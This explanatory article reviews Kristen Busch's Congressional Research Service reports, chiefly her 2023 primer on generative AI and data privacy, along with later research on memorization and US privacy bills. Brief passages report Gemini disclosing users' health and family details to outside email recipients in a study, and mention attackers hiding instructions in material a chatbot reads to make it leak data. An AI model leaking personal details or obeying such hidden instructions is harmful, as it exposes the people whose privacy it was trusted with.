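# Kristen E. Busch's Congressional Research Service reports on generative AI, data privacy and online platforms

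## Kristen Busch and the Congressional Research Service

Kristen E. Busch wrote reports on blockchain, TikTok, social media algorithms and generative AI as an Analyst in Science and Technology Policy at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff that serves members and committees of the US Congress. Busch's main work on AI is *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Data Privacy: A Primer*, an eight-page report dated 23 May 2023.

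The primer is interesting in large part because of its date. It appeared just under six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Busch was not the first at CRS to write about generative AI, as the primer cites an earlier CRS legal note on the technology and copyright. But the primer came seventeen days before CRS's general overview, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which refers readers to Busch on privacy.

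Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns it learns in existing data, called training data. According to the primer, most of this data comes from scraping, the automated copying of content from websites. Training data can therefore include personal data, which is information about an identifiable person, such as a name, address or phone number, even if that person has never used a chatbot.

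### What CRS does

CRS is part of the Library of Congress and by law works only for Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ABOUT SITE & FAQs* page, its staff help at every stage of lawmaking, from the early thinking before a bill to the oversight of existing laws. Some of that help is given through confidential memoranda, briefings and consultations for particular offices, so a list of an analyst's publications shows only part of their work.

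Busch published in three CRS formats. A Report (numbered R) is a full study, from several pages to more than a hundred. An In Focus (IF) is an executive briefing of about two pages, and an Insight (IN) is a short analysis of a fast-moving or narrow issue, as the Library of Congress (2019) described them. The format helps explain what a product leaves out, since an Insight has no room for the technical background that a Report can spend ten pages on.

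CRS serves both parties in Congress, so it understandably does not recommend policy. Its analysts describe a problem, what Congress could do about it and the likely effects.

For most of CRS's history, its reports went to Congress alone, and the public saw copies only when a member's office or a private website shared them. A March 2018 spending law, P.L. 115-141, required an official public site. A year later the site held more than 2,300 reports, and the Library of Congress was adding the In Focus and Insight series. According to East Carolina University's catalog entry for Busch's *Non-fungible tokens (NFTs)* (2022), the site gives access to every version published since 2018. CRS products have since become searchable within Congress.gov, the Library's site for bills and other congressional records, according to a Library announcement reposted by beSpacific. CRS reports carry no US copyright,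 so private archives such as EveryCRSReport can republish them in full.

CRS still works only for Congress, even though its reports are published. According to the disclaimer at the back of each report, readers should not rely on the report for anything beyond public understanding of what CRS has told Congress. CRS staff are available only to Congress, and journalists' questions go to a press address. An outside reader can't simply write to the author to ask what a sentence was meant to imply, so the exact wording matters more than it would in an ordinary think-tank paper.

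### How to read "Congress may consider"

Newcomers most often misread the phrase "Congress may consider" and its variants, "may wish to consider" and "could consider". These phrases introduce something Congress could do, which neither CRS nor Busch is endorsing.

The wording of Busch's 2022 reports shows this clearly. The Congressional Research Service's *Blockchain* (2022) invites Congress to consider the appropriate role for government, "if any". *Non-Fungible Tokens (NFTs)* (Busch, 2022) presents options for regulation on the condition that Congress first decides there is a federal role. The primer sets no such condition, but it tends to mention difficulties with the options it lists. For example, it notes that people may find a right to opt out of data collection cumbersome to use and that the right may not protect data scraped from the public web, drawbacks that an advocate for opt-outs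 would not usually volunteer.

Verbs of attribution need the same care. Phrases such as "critics contend", "proponents claim" and "some scholars dispute" attribute a claim to someone else, and a footnote often identifies the source. For example, the primer reports critics' charge that AI models depend on privacy-invasive mass collection of data, usually without consent or payment, and its footnote cites an article in *Wired*. It would be a mistake to quote that charge as a CRS finding, and worse to quote it as Busch's opinion.

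This doesn't make the reports neutral in every respect. Someone still chooses which options to list and how many caveats to give each one, and a list of new rules can lean toward regulation even if it often uses the word "may". The 2022 reports are a little more careful about this than the primer because they explicitly mention the possibility of doing nothing, which the primer leaves readers to infer.

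MeriTalk, a news site about technology in government, blurred the distinction between listing options and recommending them. Its 2023 article on the primer began by saying that Congress "should look to" the state of US privacy law when regulating generative AI, and called this the report's "bottom-line takeaway", though it later quoted the primer's actual wording, "Congress may consider". The reporter Cate Burgan went further in a later MeriTalk article, which was mainly about a June 2023 report from the Government Accountability Office (the auditing agency of Congress). She wrote that CRS had published a report that "called on lawmakers" to do this. CRS does not lobby, and the primer made no such call. It describes the gaps in US privacy law and includes a comprehensive federal law among the things Congress may consider.

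### The products that carry Busch's name

Busch's name appears on at least six CRS products, published over two years.

| Date | Number | Format | Subject | Busch's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | R47064 | Report | Blockchain and provenance | Sole author |
| July 2022 | R47189 | Report | Non-fungible tokens (NFTs) | Sole author |
| March 2023 | IN12131 | Insight | TikTok | Named author |
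| May 2023 | R47569 | Report | Generative AI and data privacy (the primer) | Sole author of the first version |
| July 2023 | IF12462 | In Focus | Social media algorithms | Named author |
| April 2024 | R48023 | Report | TikTok | One of three coordinators |

A search for Busch's name found no seventh report, though it could easily have missed one. Two related CRS products do not belong in the table. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a question-and-answer video on generative AI and data privacy (WVB00554) without naming a presenter. Meghan Stuessy wrote *Artificial intelligence executive order and considerations for federal privacy policy* (2024), an Insight on President Biden's order (IN12308).

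The blockchain report explains a kind of database that stores records in linked blocks. Software runs each block through a hash function, a one-way calculation that turns any input into a string of characters, and stores the result in the next block. Altering an old record changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and copies on the network's other computers expose the tampering. Busch focused on using blockchain to track provenance, an item's origin and history, in supply chains, digital credentials and property registries. She reported that few uses outside finance had matured by 2022 and that a Delaware state government blockchain project never launched.

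The design that prevents tampering with a blockchain also creates privacy problems. Every computer participating in a public blockchain can read an entry indefinitely. An error about a person may remain despite all efforts to correct it, and the data may no longer be confidential if someone cracks the encryption. This permanence is hard to reconcile with the European Union's data protection law, which includes a "right to be forgotten", and the US standards agency NIST had explored an "editable blockchain" partly for that reason. The question for Congress was whether existing privacy regulations adequately address these concerns.

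The NFT report builds on the blockchain one. An NFT is a unique entry on a blockchain that signifies ownership of an associated item, most often a digital picture or other collectible. The picture is usually stored elsewhere, and the buyer doesn't get the copyright unless a separate contract grants it. Prices ranged from less than $15 for roughly three-quarters of all NFTs to more than $69 million for a work by the digital artist Beeple. Buyers' identities are hidden behind long strings of characters on the blockchain, but once someone connects a string to a name, anyone can follow all of that person's transactions. An owner can pay a fee to send an NFT to a "burn address", a digital wallet that receives tokens and can never pass them on, but this only takes the NFT off the market; the record can't be deleted. Busch asked Congress whether existing privacy laws adequately cover information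 that a blockchain records permanently, and whether the harm is serious enough to justify legislation. Ten months later, the primer covered deletion again, this time for chatbots, most of which gave users no way to delete their personal information in 2023, even among the leading ones.

### Who wrote what

Busch's work is easy to confuse with that of Laurie Harris, who had the same job title at CRS and wrote its general accounts of AI. Harris wrote the June 2023 overview (IF12426) and its fourth version, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Harris also wrote *Regulating AI* (Harris, 2025), the CRS report on American and international approaches to regulation (R48555). Busch is not an author of either.

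CRS has credited the primer to different authors at different times. The text of 23 May 2023 names only Busch. Harris's overview of 9 June 2023 also cites it as "by Kristen E. Busch", so the credit was not a mistake on one title page. The April 2025 version of that overview no longer refers to the primer, and the CRS product list of February 2025 names no authors. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a new product list dated 14 April 2026, credits the primer to Ling Zhu and Laurie Harris. Zhu's other entries on the list deal mostly with data centers, cloud computing and internet policy. The updated list of 20 November 2026, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeats the credit. Busch's name is in neither 2026 list, although a few entries shorten their author lists to "et al." CRS gives no reason for the change. The University of Pennsylvania's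 library catalog still lists the work, *Generative artificial intelligence and data privacy*, under Busch.

It is unclear whether the text changed along with the names. According to its help page, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) marks a product "New" when it first appears, then changes the mark to "Updated" and assigns a new version number whenever it revises the content. The May 2023 text is marked "Version 1 · New". No later version has turned up, and the 2026 lists show neither version numbers nor publication dates beside the titles. A copy marked "Updated" would show that the text had changed. Without one, it makes sense to credit the May 2023 text to Busch and add that CRS now lists the primer under Zhu and Harris.

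*Artificial intelligence* (R48262), a directory coordinated by Harris (2024), lists the CRS experts whom congressional offices can contact about AI, and it might have helped to place Busch within CRS's work on the subject. The Federal Depository Library Program, which distributes government publications to libraries, has withdrawn it. The program's notes date the withdrawal to both February and April 2025, and East Carolina University's catalog attributes it to a request from CRS. The November 2026 product list still refers Congress to the directory, but the depository link no longer leads to a copy, so it is unconfirmed whether the directory names Busch. Busch's current post is also unconfirmed, and the change of names on the primer is not evidence either way.

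## The 2023 primer on how generative AI uses personal data

In the Congressional Research Service primer, Busch describes two privacy problems. Developers train generative AI on personal data scraped from the web, and users type personal details into chatbots, whose operators may store those details, train on them or use them for other commercial purposes. Busch notes that these concerns are not new, but that the scale of generative AI may create new challenges for Congress.

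No recording or transcript of the Congressional Research Service video on the same subject has been found, so whether Busch appears in it is unconfirmed.

### How models use data

The primer covers image and video generators and voice clones, but it focuses mostly on the large language models behind chatbots. Developers train these models on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and software adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct token more likely. Developers can then fine-tune the trained model by training it further on new data or adjusting it in some other way. Personal data can enter through scraped web pages during the original training or through users' conversations during fine-tuning.

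Busch points out that people may not know their data helped to train a model that companies sell for use in other services. She gives the examples of Khan Academy, Duolingo and Snapchat, which had built ChatGPT into their own services by 2023.

To show how much data generative AI needs, Busch uses figures from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 models. She writes that ChatGPT's model was trained "in part, on over 45 terabytes of text data". But 45 terabytes was the compressed size of the web text that Brown and colleagues downloaded, before they filtered it for quality. Filtering left 570 gigabytes, so the primer's figure is 79 times too high. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* had repeated both numbers side by side in 2021, so they were easy to find by 2023.

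GPT-3 trained on only about 44% of the 570 gigabytes of filtered web text, but it went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, because OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it rated more highly. The 45 terabytes are a reasonable measure of how much text OpenAI collected, but are little help in estimating how much of it a model could have memorized.

The primer's other figures need smaller corrections. Busch reports that GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens and puts a token at around three quarters of a word, which makes about 225 billion words, counting repeated passages each time the model saw them. She also writes that the GPT-3 models have "over 175 billion parameters", but only the largest of the eight had 175 billion, and the smallest had 125 million. These figures are for GPT-3, not ChatGPT, which came out two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper.

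### Where the data comes from

Many developers don't disclose exactly what they train on, so Busch describes the best-known public datasets. Common Crawl is a huge collection of web pages, gathered by software that visits public sites and copies them. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is another collection of web text, and LAION contains billions of images with text descriptions. Some companies may also use proprietary data.

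Google made C4 by filtering a single snapshot of Common Crawl, according to Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. A model trained on both can therefore get most of its data from one crawler. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) took 67% of its training mix from Common Crawl, and another 15% came from C4, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*.

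Busch's evidence that C4 contains sensitive information comes from an April 2023 investigation by the *Washington Post* and the Allen Institute for AI, which had re-created the dataset. According to Storybench, the journalists first asked for the 1,000 biggest websites but found that these supplied only 8% of the tokens. They then obtained all 15.7 million websites and sorted about two thirds into categories. Many of the rest no longer existed. When the journalists found their own personal websites in the data, they decided to build a public search tool.

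The biggest source was Google Patents, with 0.46% of the tokens. The personal data was spread across many smaller sites, including half a million personal blogs, and Gizmodo also mentions voter registration databases for Colorado and Florida. These databases were already public records, but people who register to vote don't usually expect their data to be used to train a chatbot.

The primer names Google, Facebook and OpenAI as users of C4. Google did use it, for its T5 and LaMDA models, and so did Facebook's parent company, Meta. The claim about OpenAI is doubtful. C4 is not among the GPT-3 datasets that Brown and colleagues list, and OpenAI published no details of GPT-4's training data. Any error here matters little for privacy, since GPT-3 was trained on text from Common Crawl anyway.

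More recent papers estimate how much personal data public training sets contain. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports frequencies of 0.07% for birthdays, 0.04% for email addresses and 0.03% for home addresses in the English text of C4, one such set. These shares are small, but the dataset is 305 gigabytes. For the Pile, another public training set, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) estimates 12.6 million occurrences of email addresses and about 300,000 of North American phone numbers, after correcting for false detections.

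### What models memorize

Personal data in a training set is a bigger problem if the model can repeat it. A model has memorized a passage from its training data if it can reproduce that passage. Training tends to cause memorization because, when a passage appears many times in the data, the best prediction of the next token is often whatever came next in that passage.

Busch writes that "academic and industry research" has found that some models may reveal personal information, and cites one study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020). The phrase is accurate, since the researchers worked at universities and at Google, OpenAI and Apple. But a reader could easily assume there was more evidence than one study of GPT-2, a model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The Google blog post that Busch quotes just before citing the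 study is also by Carlini.

Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorized, and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data. OpenAI confirmed 604, of which 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. Some of the memorized text came from just one web page. The researchers also found that larger models memorize more. In a document full of repeated web links, the largest version of GPT-2 could reproduce every link that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none without extra help.

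These results established that memorization happens, but they don't show how often an ordinary user would run into it, because the researchers had selected the most suspicious passages. Their deliberate search found contact details for only sixteen private individuals, though the exposure presumably matters to those people.

Newer studies differ on how serious the problem is. Subramani and colleagues tested whether Pythia, a family of research models trained on the Pile, would reproduce 483 pieces of personal data from it. When given the text immediately preceding each item in the original document, the largest model they tested reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses but under 5% of the phone numbers. The smallest model reproduced 2.7% of all the items.

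Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that tests of this kind overstate the danger because the prompt often contains strong hints about the answer. A model that sees a person's name and employer can guess an email address without having memorized it, and a fax number may differ by one digit from the phone number next to it. They tested older multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each answer was visible in the prompt. When they excluded the cases with strong hints, the models recovered almost no personal information.

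This is a good objection. Such hints probably explain some of the email addresses in the Pythia results, since Subramani and colleagues did not control for them. The objection applies much less to the GPT-2 study, because Carlini and colleagues weren't trying to recover any particular person's details and they confirmed whole passages against the training data.

How people prompt a model also greatly affects how often it copies its training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared deliberate attempts to extract training text with ordinary sentences, using three models whose training data is public. Ordinary sentences led to a word-for-word copy of at least 50 tokens in no more than 3 of every 10,000 outputs, against 14 to 52 for the deliberate attempts. When the models received no prompt at all, they copied about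 as much as under deliberate attempts, or more, in three of four comparisons. Most of that text was software licenses, code and templates, which do not harm privacy.

Google's audits of its own models are more reassuring still. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) both report no personal information in the models' memorized text, even though the detection software tends to produce false positives. But the audits test for long passages. *VaultGemma* (2025), which uses the Gemma 3 method, counts text as memorized only if the model, given 50 tokens from a training document, produces the next 50 exactly or almost exactly. A model could reproduce somebody's home address and still pass, as long as it didn't also reproduce the surrounding text.

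Ha and colleagues directly asked Meta's Llama 3.2 for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, including judges and politicians. The model always gave a precise birthday, and it gave a consistent email address 58% of the time and a consistent home address 54% of the time. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and famous people's birthdays are usually public. Still, a judge has good reason to worry about a chatbot that gives out home addresses, and a wrong address could put somebody else at risk.

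In ordinary use, a chatbot therefore seems unlikely to recite a private person's phone number that appears on only one or two web pages. The risk is probably higher for public figures, because many pages repeat the same facts about them. None of these studies tested the leading chatbots of late 2026, and outsiders can't easily test them, because they need the training data to tell a memorized fact from a correct guess.

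### What happens to conversations

The primer then covers information that people provide themselves. Busch gives the example of someone who reveals sensitive health information to a healthcare chatbot without realizing that the company could store it and use it to retrain its models. Many chatbots' terms of service allowed companies to reuse conversations to "develop and improve their services". Critics wanted companies to ask for consent or explain clearly what they did with the data, especially in fields such as therapy, law and finance.

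Two years later, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Most, but not all, let users opt out. Four appeared to include children's chats in training.

The policies were also hard to follow. OpenAI alone spread its rules over at least six documents, so probably few users knew what they had agreed to. King and colleagues also point out that some developers try to strip personal data from the web pages they scrape, yet train on conversations that may contain far more intimate details.

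Busch worried mainly about storage and retraining. Chatbots have since gained a memory feature that saves facts about a user and uses them in later conversations, so a disclosure can have consequences without any retraining. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had saved about participants. About 28% of these memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information about the participant.

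Saved details can also reach other people. In a demonstration described in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Google's Gemini sent emails on a user's behalf and disclosed 71% of the tested details at least once to outside recipients, although the user had not mentioned them in those conversations. Gemini mostly protected identifiers but often disclosed health and family matters, including a miscarriage and an estrangement from family. This was a proof of concept with one product, so it doesn't establish how often such leaks happen in practice. It does show that a company could promise never to train on conversations and still have a serious privacy problem.

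### Deleting personal data

Busch writes that most leading chatbots offered no way to delete personal information, but the primer also describes an important exception in Italy. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned OpenAI from using Italian users' data. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy about four weeks later, after agreeing to changes that included letting users request the removal of personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

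The best-known chatbot thus had a removal procedure, at least for some Europeans, almost a month before the primer appeared. The word "most" keeps Busch's sentence from being false, and an American reader had no rights under the GDPR. But mentioning OpenAI's concession would have made the sentence more useful.

The primer also doesn't distinguish between deleting stored data and removing its effect on a trained model. A company can delete a conversation from its servers, or a web page from a dataset, without changing a model that has already trained on it. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 could reproduce text that was no longer on the websites it came from. The only sure remedy is to retrain the model without the data, which is usually far too expensive to do for one person.

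Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" particular facts instead. According to Ha and colleagues, these methods often just suppress the fact, which can resurface when someone rephrases the question, and they tend to damage the model's other knowledge. Their own tool, Whiteout, trains the model on about ten examples that link the person to a made-up birthday or address, until it gives the false answer in place of the true one. It worked on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and resisted attempts to recover the original fact. But someone has to verify each request, and Ha and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique could plant false information about anyone.

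## The primer's options for Congress and what became of them

Busch ends the Congressional Research Service primer with five areas where Congress could act: existing privacy law, new rights for individuals, the powers of federal agencies, scraping, and research on privacy-enhancing technologies. By December 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law, though many states had. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating two leading AI companies under powers it already held in 2023.

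### Existing law and the federal bills

Federal privacy law in the United States depends largely on who holds the data. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers financial institutions, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health care providers and some related organizations, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services for children. Busch gives the example of a chatbot in a children's video game, which may have to comply with COPPA. This approach leaves gaps. HIPAA, for example, protects a diagnosis in a hospital's records, but generally not the same diagnosis when the patient types it into a general-purpose chatbot.

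State laws fill some of the gaps by letting people see their data, delete it or stop its sale. But Busch notes that some of these laws exempt public data, so it is unclear how far they apply to models trained on scraped web pages. Some people have turned to other kinds of law, such as copyright, defamation and the right of publicity, which restricts commercial use of a person's likeness.

The primer's broadest option is a comprehensive federal privacy law that specifically addresses generative AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had already suggested in 2013 that Congress strengthen consumer privacy law, and it reported in *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (March 2026) that Congress had not acted.

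A bipartisan privacy bill got through a House committee in 2022, and in April 2024 the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee and the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a draft successor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), the draft would have let people access, correct, delete and export their data, and sue over certain violations. It would also have overridden, or preempted, many state privacy laws.

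California's privacy agency objected to the preemption because it feared losing rules it was drafting to let people stop companies from using their personal information to train automated decision-making technology. The US Chamber of Commerce complained that the draft preempted too little, and it also disliked the right to sue. The 2024 effort failed. A privacy lawyer interviewed in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) said that opposition to preemption from lawmakers in California and other states defeated some of these attempts.

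The next Congress started with narrower measures. By September 2025, only two of the bills in Fazlioglu's (2025) *US Federal Privacy Legislation Tracker* had become law. One criminalizes sharing people's intimate images, including deepfakes, without their consent, and the other restricts who can obtain mortgage applicants' credit reports.

House Republicans then introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026, after more than a year of work by a party group (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, 2026, *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*). The bill would give people similar rights to see, correct and delete their data, but no right to sue, and it would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions. FPF's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* compares the bill to the narrower state laws, such as Kentucky's and Utah's, and points out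 that companies would have to challenge state laws in court one at a time.

Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes how the parties split over preemption at a June hearing. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said that 22 states had privacy laws and that people elsewhere were left out. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the bill would take away protections that Maryland and California already provide. Both are right, because a weak national law would help someone in a state with no privacy law but hurt someone in California.

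LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. In September an expert at IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small". The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027.

Narrower bills got a little further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reports a June deal in the House on a children's bill with privacy provisions. Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) describes a parental consent bill that a House subcommittee approved on 1 September. Congress was also considering a rewrite of financial privacy law, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026). The fate of these proposals later in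 the autumn is unconfirmed.

Quinlan reports that Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have passed comprehensive laws that take effect in 2027, and that a broader Vermont law follows in 2028. The patchwork of state laws that Busch described in 2023 has therefore grown, and Congress has more laws to consider when it debates preemption.

### Which rights would reach an old web page

The primer's second area covers rights that often appear in privacy bills. Companies might have to notify people or get their consent, let them opt out, delete their data on request, or limit how much data they collect and how long they keep it.

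Suppose a woman put up a personal web page in 2008 with her name, phone number and religious beliefs. A crawler copied the page, and a developer whose chatbot she has never used trained a model on the copy.

The SECURE Data Act would give her almost no protection. According to FPF, the bill's definition of personal data excludes publicly available information, including what a business has reason to believe someone lawfully made public through widely distributed media. An open web page very probably qualifies. The bill would normally require consent to use data about religious beliefs, but probably not when that data is already public. Many state laws define public information similarly.

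If she had limited the page to a specific audience, the exclusion would not apply. Even then, the bill would let her opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of her data and some automated decisions, but not of model training. Its deletion right covers data that the company got from the consumer, which might not include a crawler's copy.

Congress could write a law that did cover public pages. The rights would then differ a lot in how much they helped her:

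| Right | Would it reach her page? |
|---|---|
| Notice | Barely. The developer has no relationship with her and would probably just post a general notice that she never sees. |
| Consent | Yes. The developer would have to leave the page out unless she agreed. |
| Opt-out | Only if she learned about the copy, and perhaps only after training. |
| Deletion | It would remove the stored copy, but not what the model had already learned. |
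| Data minimization | It depends on the test. A strict one could keep the page out of the training data without any action from her. |

Requiring consent would best protect people whose data is collected, but it would also be the hardest rule for developers to follow. Developers are not going to contact the owners of all 15.7 million websites in the C4 dataset, so requiring consent for public pages would nearly ban training on large web crawls. The closest proposal in Congress to a consent rule is a July 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley. Fazlioglu writes that it would create grounds to sue a company that uses someone's data without express prior consent.

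These rights work better for conversations with a chatbot, because the company already deals with the user and can offer a setting or a delete button. But opting out can be cumbersome, and Busch notes that some scholars doubt whether notice and consent work. Cliff Bentz, a Republican at the June hearing, illustrated their concern when he said he scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes".

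Some states have tried to make opting out easier. FPF lists twelve that require companies to honor an opt-out signal that a browser sends automatically to every site. California also lets residents send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, which sell data about people they don't deal with directly. The SECURE Data Act would only order a study of browser signals. The bill also exempts internal research to improve products, and companies could try to use that exemption to justify training on conversations.

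Data minimization doesn't require users to do anything, so the main question is how strictly it limits companies. The 2024 draft would have allowed companies to use data only as needed for a product the person had requested, or for one of a fixed list of purposes. The SECURE Data Act ties the limit to the purposes a company discloses, so a developer could presumably keep using data to train AI models if it disclosed that purpose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the June hearing that such a rule doesn't really limit collection, which is hard to dispute.

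The stricter wording survived at the state level. EPIC's *America needs a strong privacy law* says that Maryland based its minimization rule on the failed federal bills. The SECURE Data Act could now preempt that rule.

### What the FTC can do

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and Busch reports that the agency reaffirmed in early 2023 that this power extends to AI. Deception is simpler to apply. A company deceives its users if it promises not to train on their conversations and then does. No developer promised anything to the woman with the old web page, so the FTC would have to argue that using her page was unfair. That generally means showing that the use caused substantial harm, that she could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and that the benefits did not outweigh it.

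The agency has accused a company of using AI unfairly before. In December 2023 it alleged that the drugstore chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition unfairly to watch customers. Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that banned it from using the technology for five years, according to Laurie Harris's Congressional Research Service report *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Busch asks whether agencies need more specific powers or more resources to oversee AI and privacy. On competition, she cites Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, who worried that the need for huge amounts of data could help big companies grow bigger. The 2024 privacy draft would have given the FTC a new bureau about as large as its existing consumer protection and competition bureaus. Congress never passed the draft, so the agency still relies mostly on its general powers.

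The FTC has started using its powers on AI developers. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

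This supports Khan's 2023 statement, which Busch quotes, that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". But a subpoena only gathers evidence, and the FTC had not announced any finding against either company by early December. Privacy also seems to be one part of an investigation that is largely about safety.

### Scraping

No federal law banned the scraping of public web data when Busch wrote the primer. The closest was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that penalizes people who access a computer "without authorization". Some courts had held that this does not apply to public websites, because a page that anyone can open without a password requires no authorization. The best-known ruling was a federal appeals court's 2022 decision about a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles.

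Under these rulings, scraping a public page is not hacking, but a scraper can still violate copyright law or a website's terms of use. Later rulings may have changed how courts apply the Act to public websites, but this is unconfirmed.

Busch's main example of scraping outside generative AI is Clearview AI, which collected more than 20 billion images from the web, including profile photos, for facial recognition tools that it supplied to police and others. But journalists, researchers and civil society groups also scrape, and a broad ban could have stopped the *Washington Post* investigation of C4, which relied on scraped data. Limits on scraping might also protect the largest companies, which already have their data and can block rivals from collecting more.

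One way around this is to restrict what people do with scraped data rather than scraping itself. According to Harris, the European Union has since February 2025 banned AI systems that collect facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. The ban targets Clearview's business but doesn't affect most journalists.

The SECURE Data Act could leave Americans with less protection against a company like Clearview than they had when Busch wrote the primer. FPF notes that the bill's definition of biometric data excludes data generated from photographs, even when a company uses that data to identify someone. The bill could also preempt Illinois's biometric privacy law.

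### Research on privacy-enhancing technologies

The last option is to fund research on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while revealing less about individuals. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise during training so that no one person's data has much effect on the result. Federated learning trains a model on many separate devices, which send back updates instead of the raw data.

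Busch also mentions smaller models that use less data or keep it out of the cloud, and warns that these may worsen bias. A smaller dataset may contain too few examples from some groups for a model to learn to serve them well. This concern is fair, but it applies only to using less data. Running a model on someone's own phone keeps their conversations away from the company and need not shrink the training data, but it does not protect people whose details are already in that data.

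In January 2025, GAO asked a panel of 12 experts about AI and privacy, and they described a similar tradeoff. Models for health or finance need accurate and often intimate information to be useful, so removing data to protect privacy can make them noticeably worse. The experts recommended privacy-enhancing technologies but did not think they would be enough. Differential privacy gives up some usefulness for privacy, and encryption can't stop a model from inferring a sensitive fact from harmless ones. The experts also warned that personal data can be hard to remove once an AI system has collected it.

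For a while the government did roughly what the primer suggests. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI directed the National Science Foundation to fund a research network on these technologies and the standards agency NIST to write guidelines for evaluating differential privacy. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the instructions but not necessarily all the research. The 2024 privacy draft would also have set up a pilot program to encourage companies to use the technologies.

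GAO's own criticism was about how federal agencies use AI. It compared guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for those agencies, with ten of the challenges the experts had raised. The guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed eight. For instance, OMB told agencies to make sure developers had adequate software tools but named none for differential privacy. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps through new guidance or by helping agencies share information, and OMB did not comment on the draft. Better guidance would protect people's tax or benefit records, but it would not affect how private companies use scraped web pages.

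### Laurie Harris's broader work on regulation

Harris's two CRS publications on AI treat privacy as one issue among many, and their difference from the primer is clearest with therapy chatbots. The primer covers only what these services do with their users' data. In the April 2025 version of the general overview (IF12426), Harris asks whether generative AI needs restrictions in high-risk settings such as mental health therapy. Such restrictions could address dangerous advice, which a chatbot might give even if it handles patients' data properly.

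Harris also asks whether Congress can rely on companies to test their own models or should require independent tests, and whether it should help workers retrain or give universities and start-ups access to computing power. The overview adds two privacy risks that the primer does not mention. Attackers can hide instructions in the material a chatbot reads that make it leak sensitive data, and a foreign company such as China's DeepSeek may store Americans' data abroad.

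The longer report on regulation (R48555) lists leaving the law as it is among the options. Harris gives the argument for this, that new rules might slow American companies, and the argument against it, that states will keep filling the gap with their own laws. Fewer than 30 of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills.

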